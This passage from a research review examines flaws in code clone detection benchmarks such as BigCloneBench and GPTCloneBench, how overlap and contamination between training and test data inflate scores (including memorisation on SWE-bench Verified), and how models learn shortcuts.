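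Which detector works best also depends on the functionality. With contrastive learning, CodeBERT had an accuracy of 95% on "Shuffle Array in Place", while CodeGrid had 52%. But CodeGrid reached 94% on "Secure Hash", and was the only one of the three detectors to do well on it. So an average over 23 functionalities is a poor predictor of how a detector will do on any particular one.

Roy and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they trained UniXcoder, another pre-trained code model, to match Java and Python solutions to the same contest problem. On a balanced test set of problems that were not in the training data, it had an F1 of 0.924 and a precision of 0.949. So a detector can do very well on unseen functionalities, at least when the new problems come from the same kind of contest.

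The same model had an F1 of only 0.259 on BigCloneBench, where always answering "clone" would have scored about 0.25 because about 14% of the test pairs were clones. Transfer in the other direction was also poor. UniXcoder trained on BigCloneBench had an F1 of 0.940 on that dataset but 0.269 on the contest problems, where its accuracy was about 52%. The contest problems also required it to compare Java with Python, so new functionalities were only part of the difficulty.

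### Do language models generalise better?

General-purpose language models don't need special training to detect clones. Kitsios and colleagues gave three of them a definition of a clone, one example of a clone pair and one of a non-clone pair, then asked about a new pair. They counted the new pair's functionality as "seen" if the two examples came from it and "unseen" otherwise. Each model classified 404 pairs from the rebalanced BigCloneBench.

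The last column is for a contrastive prompt, whose two examples share one snippet to highlight what separates a clone from a non-clone.

| Model | Seen functionality | Unseen functionality | Unseen, contrastive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 (66%) | 0.61 (68%) | 0.66 (69%) |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 (68%) | 0.59 (63%) | 0.62 (64%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled Qwen) | 0.70 (70%) | 0.68 (68%) | 0.69 (67%) |

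Most of these F1 scores are no higher than the 0.67 that a detector would get by labelling every pair a clone, but the accuracies are clearly above 50%. The language models got low F1 scores because they labelled few pairs as clones. Their accuracy on BigCloneBench was much higher than the 51% or 52% of the ordinary detectors trained on SemanticCloneBench.

The language models' F1 fell by an average of only 3 points between seen and unseen functionalities, compared with 31 points for trained detectors, and Kitsios and colleagues conclude that language models generalise better. The two drops aren't really comparable, because an unseen functionality is missing from all the labelled pairs a trained detector learned from, but only from the two examples in a language model's prompt. The language models have almost certainly been trained on plenty of code that copies files or computes hashes. Their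 small drop shows mainly that they didn't rely much on the examples. Llama's accuracy was even slightly higher when the examples came from another functionality.

On OpenJudge, the same models had F1 scores of 0.95 to 0.99 with every prompt. Kitsios and colleagues attribute this to OpenJudge's stricter and less ambiguous definition of a clone, but warn that the models may have memorised some of the programs. OpenJudge's non-clones are probably also easier to identify, because they solve different problems, whereas BigCloneBench's non-clones all come from a search for the same functionality. Some of the BigCloneBench clones that the models seemed to miss may also have been mislabelled.

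In a more recent test, Roy and colleagues ran two small code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on 10,000 pairs from GPTCloneBench, a dataset of clones written by a language model. Their F1 scores were 0.454 and 0.120, but both had an accuracy close to 50%. The trained detectors did no better. A merged version of two UniXcoder detectors had an F1 of 0.450 and an accuracy of about 51%, while a single detector trained on both of their datasets had an F1 of 0.151 and an accuracy of about 50%. The merged version had a higher F1 because it labelled more pairs as clones. The non-clones in this test came from different functionalities, which a code model should often be able to tell apart, so a fault in the test pairs could also explain the low accuracies.

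Marchezan and colleagues got much better results from a larger model. Given no examples, the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did about as well on GPTCloneBench as a detector they had trained on part of the same data. That detector's F1 was between 0.87 and 0.98, depending on the programming language. Two other models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5, did significantly worse. A version of the detector trained only on Python worked well on Java and C#, but less well on C. None of these experiments included the strongest language models of 2026, which may do considerably better.

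## What has replaced BigCloneBench, and is it better?

No single dataset has replaced BigCloneBench, and many researchers still use it. Most of the alternatives have more reliable clone labels, but they cover narrower or more artificial kinds of code, and several have their own shortcuts. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul list the candidates without recommending any.

### Continued use

Zixian Zhang and Takfarinas Saber used BigCloneBench in two 2025 papers. *AST-Enhanced or AST-Overloaded?* uses a filtered version with 8,876 methods, and its best detector has an F1 of 0.954. *MAGNET* uses FA-AST's version, which has ten functionalities, and reports an F1 of 0.965. It describes the dataset as "well-suited" to semantic clone detection because most of its clones are in WT3/T4. The 2025 audit found about 94% of the labels in that class wrong under the strict definition.

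Neither paper mentions the disputed labels among its limitations. The first says that relying on one Java dataset may limit its findings, and the second mainly discusses speed and extending the method to other languages. Both versions leave out methods without labelled pairs, but this doesn't correct any labels.

One result in *MAGNET* fits the earlier evidence about shortcuts. The detector combines a syntax tree with two graphs, one for the order in which statements run and one for how data moves between them. The syntax tree alone gives an F1 of 0.956, while the two graphs without the tree give 0.406. The graphs are closer to what the code does, yet they add almost nothing to the tree. They may also just be a poor way of presenting code to this model.

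Researchers were still using BigCloneBench in 2026, in a study of test case selection with ModernBERT and in Roy and colleagues' work on merged detectors, which also used other datasets.

BigCloneBench is still suitable for testing detectors of textual clones (Types 1 to 3), as Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul accept. If two methods share most of their text, a judge's mistake about their functionality matters much less. The downloadable release has roughly 160,000 labelled clones that are at least 50% similar, which is plenty for measuring recall. But these clones no longer distinguish between trained detectors, all of which found more than 96% of the clones in each textual class in *MAGNET*'s comparison.

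### Can BigCloneBench be repaired?

Li and colleagues tried to repair BigCloneBench in 2023, but Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul dispute the repair. Correcting the labels requires choosing a definition of a clone, and researchers disagree about that definition. Under the strict definition, the audit's error rate implies that only about 500,000 of the 8.4 million WT3/T4 pairs would remain clones. To find them, people would have to reread the accepted methods, because the original judges didn't record whether the functionality was a method's main purpose.

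Correcting the clone labels would not remove the shortcuts either. Every labelled non-clone would still contain an exemplar function, and each functionality would still have its own vocabulary.

### The main alternatives

The alternatives differ mostly in where their clone labels come from:

| Dataset | Code | Size | Basis for a clone label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OJClone | Student programs in C and C++ | 52,000 programs for 104 problems | Both programs solve the same problem |
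| Google Code Jam (Java version) | Contest programs | 1,669 programs for 12 problems | Both programs solve the same problem |
| SemanticCloneBench | Stack Overflow answers in four languages | 4,000 clone pairs | Same question, then two student judges |
| GPTCloneBench | Rewrites by GPT-3.5 in four languages | 37,149 clone pairs | Manual checks, filtering and tests |
| Kamino | Python code by several language models | About 79,000 clone pairs | Unit tests and a similarity filter |
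| FEMPD | Java methods from open-source projects | 1,342 equivalent and 852 non-equivalent pairs | Tests, then three student judges |

### Contest solutions

Researchers can get clone labels from programming contests and courses with little extra work. An online judge runs each submitted program on test inputs, and researchers count any two programs for the same problem as clones. *CodeXGLUE* (2021) uses the same student programs as OJClone but calls the dataset POJ-104.

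*SEED* (2021) states the assumption behind these labels, that submissions for the same problem "usually" do the same thing with different syntax. But the judge's tests may miss a bug, so two accepted submissions can behave differently, and two students may write nearly the same program, making the pair a textual clone. Still, these labels are probably much more accurate than BigCloneBench's, because each program has one well-defined job.

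The larger problem is that contest code is unlike most software. A contest program reads some input, solves a puzzle and prints the answer. The non-clone pairs also solve different problems, so a model can still use topic to tell them from clones. In *AST-Enhanced or AST-Overloaded?*, Zhang and Saber left out Google Code Jam because "exceptionally high" scores made it unsuitable for a meaningful comparison. A few months later, in *MAGNET*, they reported an F1 of 0.992 on the same dataset as evidence that their detector generalises better than others.

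That second experiment doesn't test generalisation to new problems. It splits 1,664 programs at random, with 1,000 for training and, judging by the number of pairs, 332 each for validation and testing. The programs cover only 12 problems, so those in the test set almost certainly solve problems that also appear in the training set.

A benchmark with more problems would be harder to memorise. CF-500, which *SEED* introduced for this reason, has more than 23,000 C programs for 500 problems. CodeNet is far larger, with about 14 million programs, but Marchezan and colleagues point out that it has no explicit clone labels and doesn't guarantee that two programs are equivalent. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul also raise a problem with its licence.

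### Stack Overflow answers

Al-omari, Roy and Chen based *SemanticCloneBench* on the idea that correct answers to the same programming question should do the same thing. They took answers in Java, C, C# and Python that contained a complete function of at least ten lines and had more upvotes than downvotes. They then used the clone detector NiCad to remove textual clones.

Two summer students spent 114 hours checking the remaining candidates, until they had 1,000 clone pairs in each language. Unlike BigCloneBench's judges, they looked at both members of each pair. They accepted 4,000 of 7,431 pairs, or 54%, so answering the same question is by itself weak evidence that two pieces of code are clones.

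SemanticCloneBench contains no non-clones, so researchers who use it have to add their own, usually by pairing answers to different questions. The two answers in such a pair are easy to tell apart by topic. The pairs that the students rejected would have been a harder test, because both answers in each pair address the same question.

Using a detector as a filter also biases the benchmark against similar detectors. Al-omari and colleagues later ran NiCad on the 1,000 Java clones with looser settings, and it found 40. They had already removed the clones NiCad found most easily, so this 4% recall is a poor estimate of how many semantic clones it would find in ordinary code.

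Changing the dataset can change which detector looks best. Pinku and colleagues found that C4, a detector designed to compare code in different languages, did about as well as the others on BigCloneBench and GPTCloneBench, but was about 7% ahead on SemanticCloneBench.

### Clones written by language models

A language model can generate as many clones as researchers want, but someone has to check them. *Unveiling the potential of large language models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 was only 62% accurate when writing semantic clones of code from SemanticCloneBench.

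GPTCloneBench gave GPT-3.5 the same kind of task and then filtered the results. Marchezan and colleagues report that the filtering used manual checks, software tools and functional tests. The original fragments come from SemanticCloneBench, so training on one of these datasets and testing on the other is not an independent test.

GPTCloneBench also has 19,288 "false semantic" pairs. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul note that these are Type-1 and Type-2 clones, called false only because their text is too similar for them to count as semantic clones. The name suggests non-clones, but a detector trained with these pairs as non-clones can learn to label code that looks different as clones and code that looks almost the same as non-clones. It would score very well on similar test pairs, but in use it would reject exact copies.

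Unrelated code isn't an ideal source of non-clones either. Marchezan and colleagues warn that a model can rely on trivial cues if the non-clones are too different, and that similar-looking non-clones must be selected carefully. They avoid part of the problem by training their detector only on clone pairs, but they still need non-clones to test it.

Kamino contains pairs of solutions that several language models wrote for tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python programming tasks. The solutions were checked with unit tests, and the pairs were filtered using CodeBLEU, a measure of code similarity. Two solutions that pass the tests probably do the same job on inputs like those in the tests, but they may differ on other inputs.

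The style of model-generated code is another possible shortcut. Suppose each clone pair has one human-written function and one by GPT-3.5, and a researcher adds non-clones by pairing human-written functions. A detector could then label the pairs correctly by recognising stylistic patterns in GPT-3.5's code, such as its variable names. Using several models, as Kamino does, makes the patterns of any one model less useful. But if all the clones are model-written and the non-clones are not, a detector could still learn the patterns that the models' code has in common.

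*Assessing the Code Clone Detection Capability of Large Language Models* (2024) compares how well GPT models detect human-written clones from BigCloneBench and model-written ones from GPTCloneBench, using code samples of similar size. The comparison can't isolate the effect of coding style, because the two datasets also differ in label accuracy. A model that correctly rejects BigCloneBench's mislabelled pairs will score lower on human-written code.

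In *Launder-Bench*, Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the shortcut from a related task. A coding agent rewrote whole software projects, and detectors had to decide whether two projects had a common source. Every pair in the test includes at least one rewritten project, so finding a model's style in one project doesn't reveal the answer. The hardest negative pairs match a rewritten project with an independent one that has the same purpose. The best detector that could handle the full benchmark had an AUROC of 0.66, meaning that it ranked a random positive pair above a random negative one 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

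In Launder-Bench, some positive pairs consist of two rewritten projects but no negative pairs do, so a detector could still use the rewriting model's style in both projects as a clue. The benchmark also tests whether code shares an origin, so two independent projects that do the same job count as a negative pair. Its low scores therefore don't show how much style contributes to high scores on GPTCloneBench or Kamino, and nobody seems to have measured that contribution.

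### Pairs checked by running them

Higo (2024), in *Dataset of Functionally Equivalent Java Methods*, started from IJaDataset, the same code collection as BigCloneBench, but found candidate pairs by running the code. He grouped methods with the same input and output types and used a program called EvoSuite to generate tests for each one. Two methods became a candidate pair if each passed all of the other's tests.

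This produced 13,710 candidate pairs. Three master's students all read the same 2,194 pairs, no two of which shared a method, and decided whether the two methods in each pair always returned the same output for the same input. They accepted 1,342 pairs and rejected 852. They initially disagreed on 296 pairs (13.5%) and had to discuss them, a rate close to the 14.5% among BigCloneBench's judges.

These non-clones are much harder to recognise than pairs of solutions to different problems, because the methods in all 852 pairs had passed each other's tests. In one example, both methods check whether two tables of numbers are equal, but one returns "false" for an empty table and the other returns "true". EvoSuite generated 17 tests for the two methods, and none of them revealed the difference.

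Detectors did badly on FEMPD. Accuracy was 61.3% for ASTNN, 64.0% for InferCode and 49.3% for NIL, a text-based detector. Always answering "clone" would give 61.2%. Higo chose the cutoffs for ASTNN and InferCode that gave the highest accuracy on these same pairs, so their scores are slightly inflated. However, he seems to have retrained ASTNN on only equivalent pairs, which would help explain why it labelled 90% of the non-equivalent ones as clones.

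FEMPD covers a narrow range of code. To make testing practical, Higo kept only methods that return a value and use nothing beyond basic Java types and two standard libraries, which left 257,012 of about 23 million. File copying, BigCloneBench's largest functionality, is almost entirely missing because it mostly needs other libraries.

### Is running code better than asking people?

*CodeWalk*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Berkeley, rechecked FEMPD with tests generated in two separate ways. It kept a pair only if both sets of tests confirmed its label. Pairs labelled equivalent had to give the same output on every input, and pairs labelled non-equivalent had to give different outputs on at least one.

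| Label in FEMPD | Pairs | Survived the recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 1,342 | 994 (74%) |
| Not equivalent | 852 | 159 (19%) |

These pairs entered FEMPD because EvoSuite's tests had missed their differences, and one of the two rechecking methods reused EvoSuite's tests, so the recheck doesn't show that 81% of the "not equivalent" labels are wrong. Surprisingly, as many as 159 survived, perhaps because *CodeWalk* ran the tests differently. People can notice a difference that the tests never trigger, as the empty table shows.

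The researchers decided not to use BigCloneBench because most of the labelled clones they sampled failed the same checks. They don't give the sample size or the exact proportion that failed, so their result adds only weak support to the audit.

Tests can also reject pairs that most programmers would call clones. One clone pair in SemanticCloneBench consists of two C# functions that convert text to a whole number. Both turn "12" into 12, but given "1a", which isn't a number, one returns 9 and the other returns 59. A test generator that tries random text would reject the pair.

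Running code can check whether two methods return the same results, which is a narrower question than whether they are clones. If a programmer wants to replace one method with another, a single differing output may matter, so tests are the better check, preferably with someone reading the code as well. For finding every place that may have the same bug, human judgement works better, because two methods can share a purpose and a bug but return different results.

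Filtering by tests can also make a dataset easier. *CodeWalk* discards non-equivalent pairs whose differences its tests miss, and these probably include many of the subtlest. On 86 single pairs, half of them equivalent, GPT-5.6-Sol was right 98.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B 79.1%. When the researchers made the task harder by joining ten pairs into two long programs, with each method's output feeding into the next, GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy fell to 72.3%. It still recognised almost all the non-equivalent programs but accepted only 46% of the equivalent ones.

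## How much does overlap between training and test data raise scores?

In ordinary datasets, overlap has raised scores by between zero and about 20 percentage points. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2019) tested a tool that guesses variable names in JavaScript. Its accuracy was 55% on a test set that included near-copies of training files and 34% on one that didn't. By contrast, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), the strongest language models of 2024 scored almost as well on newly written problems as on a public test.

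### Kinds of overlap

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact copies | The same source file in two projects |
| Near-copies | Two versions of a file that differ in a few lines, or a reworded exam question |
| Items from one source | Two scans of one patient, or two files by one author or from one project |
| Contamination | A benchmark question and its answer on a web page that a language model learned from |

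These kinds can combine, since a contaminated training set may contain exact or reworded copies of the benchmark.

Training and test items from the same source can raise scores even when they don't look alike. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from images of their tissue. The same patients were in its training and test sets, so a model could do well by recognising patients. The same problem arises when a clone pair in the training set shares a method with one in the test set.

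*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) uses a wider definition of contamination that also includes training on other items from the same distribution, such as one random half of a benchmark when the other half is the test. Every in-distribution score is contaminated by that definition.

### The mixture formula

Let c be the share of test items that overlap with the training data. If the score is a plain average over items, as accuracy is, then

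measured score = (1 − c) × score on new items + c × score on overlapping items

Suppose a quarter of the test items overlap, and a model gets 55% of the new items and 95% of the overlapping ones right. Its measured score is

0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.65

which is 10 points more than a user with only new items will see. In general,

inflation = c × (score on overlapping items − score on new items)

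No model can score above 100% on the overlapping items, so overlap inflates the overall score by at most c × (1 − score on new items). This limit is about 11 points for the model in the example, but only 1.25 points for a model that gets 95% of new items right with the same overlap. Overlap therefore raises the scores of weak models more than those of strong ones, if both have memorised the copies equally well.

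The formula attributes the whole difference between the two groups of items to overlap, but the overlapping items may have been easier to begin with. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found that easier programming-contest problems were more likely to have a close match in a language model's training data. The formula also doesn't account for cases where copies of some test items in the training data help the model with other test items.

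### When should a test include repeats?

Overlap does no harm if the same duplicates appear equally often in real use, so Allamanis recommends asking what data a tool will have to work on before removing any. For a tool that suggests the next word of code, duplicates should be removed, because programmers paste copied code instead of typing it.

The JavaScript tool, JsNice, restores readable names to scrambled code. Its developers told Allamanis that users often submit files with common libraries bundled in, so recognising libraries from its training data is part of the tool's job. For those users, 55% may be a better estimate of its accuracy than 34%.

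If repeats are less common in use than in the test, putting their share in use into the formula gives the expected score. The model in the example would score 0.59 for a user if 10% of that user's items were repeats.

### How do researchers find copies?

The simplest way to find overlap is to compute a short code, called a hash, from all the characters in each item and look for items with the same hash. This is fast, but it misses copies that differ by even one space.

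A looser method is to look for shared runs of n words, called n-grams. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI counted a shared run of 13 words as contamination for GPT-3, and one of 50 characters for GPT-4.

Researchers can also ignore word order and compare the sets of words in two items, using the Jaccard coefficient. Yang and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. One problem begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", and a reworded version begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". The two openings have five words in common (Janet's, ducks, 16, eggs, day) out of nine different words in total, so

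J = 5 / 9 ≈ 0.56

Allamanis counted two code files as duplicates if the Jaccard coefficient of their names and constants was both above 0.8 and, when repeats were counted separately, above 0.7. The two openings don't meet the first threshold, so they would not count as duplicates. The n-gram method would not match them either, because the longest run of words shared by the complete problems is "muffins for her friends", which is four words rather than the required 13.

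N-gram matching can also produce false alarms. Yang and colleagues show two different algebra questions that have the same four answer options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on), which alone are enough for a match.

### Reworded and translated copies

To find out how much training on reworded test questions can raise scores, Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the questions in three benchmarks until an n-gram check no longer matched them to the originals. They then trained models with 13 billion parameters on the rewritten questions and tested the models on the originals.

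| Benchmark | Before | After training on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 36.0% | 81.1% |

On HumanEval, the small model beat GPT-4, which scored 67.0%. Training on a Chinese translation of MMLU raised the score on the English original to 80.9%, though the two versions have almost no words in common.

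These gains are possible when someone trains on the whole test. The researchers went through the rewritten MMLU questions 16 times, which no developer would do by accident. They also searched real training data, using embeddings to find the closest items to each test question and GPT-4 to decide which were copies. In CodeAlpaca, a training set generated by GPT-3.5, they found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval. By the formula, a model that solves 36% of new problems could gain at most 8 points from these copies (0.128 × 0.64), if they helped only with the problems they matched.

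Spiesberger and colleagues ran a larger search on Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. The search covered all the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the rest. Every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, had at least one match that posed the same task or contained the key to solving it. So did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. The researchers then tried the filters that developers of well-known models had described, and none removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs.

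Two different programs for the same task are semantic clones, so a filter that caught all these matches would have to solve semantic clone detection, the problem BigCloneBench was meant to test. Spiesberger and colleagues tried two filters, one based on clone detection and one based on UniXcoder, and each removed about 0.2% of the MBPP matches.

Some of these matches may not count as contamination. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its match is a function that does the same. This is a common exercise, and people who program with language models ask for such functions too, so much of this overlap would be legitimate for them.

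### Duplicates in code datasets

Allamanis searched for duplicates in ten collections of code used to train models. The makers of all ten had tried to remove exact copies, but between 5% and 69% of the items still had duplicates, depending on the collection. Reading 200 of the reported pairs turned up no false alarms, but couldn't show how many duplicates the search had missed.

The experiments used a random split, with half of the files for training, a tenth for validation and the rest for testing. Both columns of the table show results for the same models, and only the test files differ.

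| Task | Measure | With copies of training files | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next word of code | Accuracy | 55.1% | 49.1% |
| Predict the next word, names only | Accuracy | 17.7% | 8.6% |
| Name a method (code2vec) | F1 | 51.0% | 44.7% |
| Name a variable (JsNice) | Accuracy | 55.0% | 34.4% |
| Complete a text constant (PHOG) | Accuracy | 43.9% | 25.6% |

Names and text constants suffered most. They are hard to guess in new code but easy to remember from a copy.

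About 24% of the test files in this collection had copies in the training data. If those files also contained 24% of the variables, then by the formula JsNice would need an accuracy of 120% on them to reach 55% overall. They must therefore have contained at least 31% of the variables. This means c must be measured in the units that researchers score, which may not be whole files.

In one large Java collection, splitting the data by project cut the share of test files with copies in the training data from 24% to 9%.

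Allamanis also found that larger versions of the word-predicting model benefited more from duplicates. When test data duplicates training data, a large model can therefore beat a small one partly because it remembers more. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports a similar result for language models trained from scratch on text that included copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose with the number of copies and the size of the model, but tests on altered versions of the questions indicated that the models had memorised answers rather than learned to solve the problems.

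### Leakage across the sciences

Kapoor and Narayanan found that the problem extended beyond code. They collected 22 papers in which researchers from 17 fields had pointed out errors in their own field's use of machine learning. Those papers identified 294 studies with errors, and all 22 reported some form of leakage, where a model could use information in the test that it wouldn't have in practice.

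Leakage is broader than overlap. Two of their eight types of leakage are overlap as defined here: duplicates in the data, and training and test items that depend on each other. Others include having no test set, using data from the future, and giving a model a feature that reveals the answer. For example, one study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it.

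Kapoor and Narayanan then reviewed 12 papers on predicting civil wars. Four of the papers claimed that complex models did much better than logistic regression, a simple and much older method. All four had leakage. In three of them, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, or had reused data prepared that way. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression.

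By May 2024, Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 studies affected by leakage across 30 fields. In one review of satellite imaging, all 17 papers used training and test data that were not independent. The list includes only fields where somebody had looked for errors and found them, so the total of 648 is not an error rate. It also doesn't measure how much each score was inflated.

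### A new version of an arithmetic test

Researchers usually can't search a commercial language model's training data, so Zhang and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, which had been public since 2021. They called the test GSM1k and kept it private.

A lower score on GSM1k could mean that its problems are harder than GSM8K's, so the researchers compared the difficulty of the two tests. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems. Two language models that predate GSM8K also each scored about the same on both tests.

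Some newer models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models scored lower, while the strongest models, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. Even models with a clear drop could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of them.

Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign that they may have seen it, tended to have larger gaps. But the correlation was only 0.36. For example, two versions of Mixtral had similar gaps even though one assigned GSM8K the highest probability of all the models and the other the lowest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained models on problems resembling GSM8K, or picked the version of a model that scored best on it.

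The small gaps of the strongest models show that GSM8K was a fair guide to how well these models handled new problems of the same kind. The gaps don't rule out that the models had seen the test, since a model that solves 95% of new problems can gain at most 5 points from memorising every old one.

### Adding test questions on purpose

Another way to measure the effect of contamination is to train two versions of a model, one with test questions in its training data and one without. The results vary widely.

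*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a large effect. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned (trained further) on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six benchmarks scored 53.3% on average, compared with 42.5% for a version fine-tuned on 15,000 ordinary examples. A third version, fine-tuned on 1.2 million ordinary examples without the benchmarks, scored 61.2%, so a large amount of good training data helped more than training on the benchmarks did.

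The timing of the exposure seems to matter. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), including five copies of a test in the early, general stage of training gave models no consistent advantage. After fine-tuning, the contaminated models were ahead by more than 2% in all but one case. Comparing scores straight after the general stage could therefore miss an effect that appears later. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports that training on more fresh text weakens the effect, so it should be smaller in models trained on very large collections.

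Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 10,000 examples, including 500 reworded problems from one half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. These models were 13 to 17 points more accurate on that half than models trained only on ordinary examples. They were also 10 to 11 points more accurate on the other half, which had no copies in the training data. The mixture formula would not predict this second gain, because it counts the other half as new.

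This result may not apply to other benchmarks. Part of Olmo 3's gain on the uncopied half came from the comparison model getting worse during training. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, reworded copies barely helped and sometimes lowered the score. Reworded copies of MBPP problems also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55% to 67%, so the model had probably learned something useful about programming.

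Developers who have the training data can also compare a model's scores on test questions that share many n-grams with that data and on questions that share few. *HRM-Text* (2026) did this for a 1-billion-parameter model and found a significant difference on only one benchmark. That difference disappeared when the matching used longer n-grams. This check would also miss reworded copies.

### Have language models memorised SWE-bench?

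The strongest evidence of contamination in recent models comes from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given a report and the project's code, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 of these tasks that engineers had checked.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the bug report, for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

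The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that one of its earlier models often failed. About 82 of these (59.4%), or 16% of the benchmark, had serious flaws, such as requiring a function name that the bug report never mentions. If nobody could solve those tasks without inside knowledge, a model that lacked it could score at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

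GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django, the project being fixed, had added this setting around version 4.1. This information about the fix wasn't in the task, though the model may have learned it from Django's public release notes rather than from the benchmark.

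In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much familiarity raises scores. They disguised each project by renaming its files, functions and classes, reordering its code, rewriting the code near the bug and rewording the bug report, but they kept the bug and the tests the same.

| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
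| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Gemini's score dropped the most, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the clearest signs of memorisation. For the other three models, they also tested each change separately. Renaming alone lowered scores by 6 to 7 points, while rewording the bug report lowered them by at most 2.

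The disguise might have made the tasks harder. To check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and its score stayed at 17.3%. This supports their explanation only weakly, because the model solved about 19 of these tasks. A drop in the same proportion as on the original benchmark would have been only four or five tasks, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

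Familiarity with a project is also partly a legitimate advantage, because many programmers work on Django and a model familiar with it is more useful to them. The disguise removes that familiarity along with any memory of the fixes, so the drops of 6 to 14 points probably overstate the effect of memorised answers. They are closer to the drop a programmer should expect when using the same model on a private project unfamiliar to it.

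Models also differ in how much they recall. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), models build whole programs from specifications, each based on a public project. The paper measures the share of 12-token sequences in a model's code that also appear in the original project. For Claude Fable 5, this share was above 50% on 30 tasks and reached 98% on one. For eight other models, it never exceeded 50%. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) reports that models gave near-verbatim Stack Overflow answers in a test about software projects. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers told models to ignore what they already knew, though that instruction could have lowered accuracy in other ways too.

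On this evidence, contamination and familiarity explain a noticeable part of some scores, but not the larger part. All four models Chen and colleagues tested kept more than 70% of their original score on the disguised projects. These were not the strongest models of late 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on those.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, having found fewer signs of memorisation there and no model that could reproduce a complete fix. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Some of the faulty tests rejected correct fixes and others accepted incomplete ones, so the flaws could have raised or lowered scores.

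## Where else have models scored well by shortcuts?

Models have scored well by using shortcuts in medicine and software security, among other fields. One network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied partly on which hospital had taken them. On a popular benchmark for finding security flaws in code, a program that only counted words came within ten points of the best detector. Removing duplicate examples would not fix either problem.

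### Why does training favour shortcuts?

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures made in the same way, but it did no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned their positions. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original kind of picture, because the moons were smaller. A test on such pictures can't show whether a network uses position, pixel count or shape, and nothing in the training data indicates that shape is the right one.

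Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a penalty for answers that are wrong or not confident enough. The model can reduce its loss by using any feature that predicts the label, even one unrelated to the task.

Suppose a model has to label items +1 or −1, and each item has two features that are also +1 or −1. The hard feature h always equals the label y, but the network learns it slowly. The easy feature e equals the label in only 95% of training items, but the network learns it almost at once. The model computes a score

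s = a·e + b·h

and answers with the sign of s. The usual loss for one item is

loss = ln(1 + exp(−y·s))

At the start a and b are 0, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If the model learns only the easy feature, the best value of a is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, which lowers the average loss by 71%, to 0.199.

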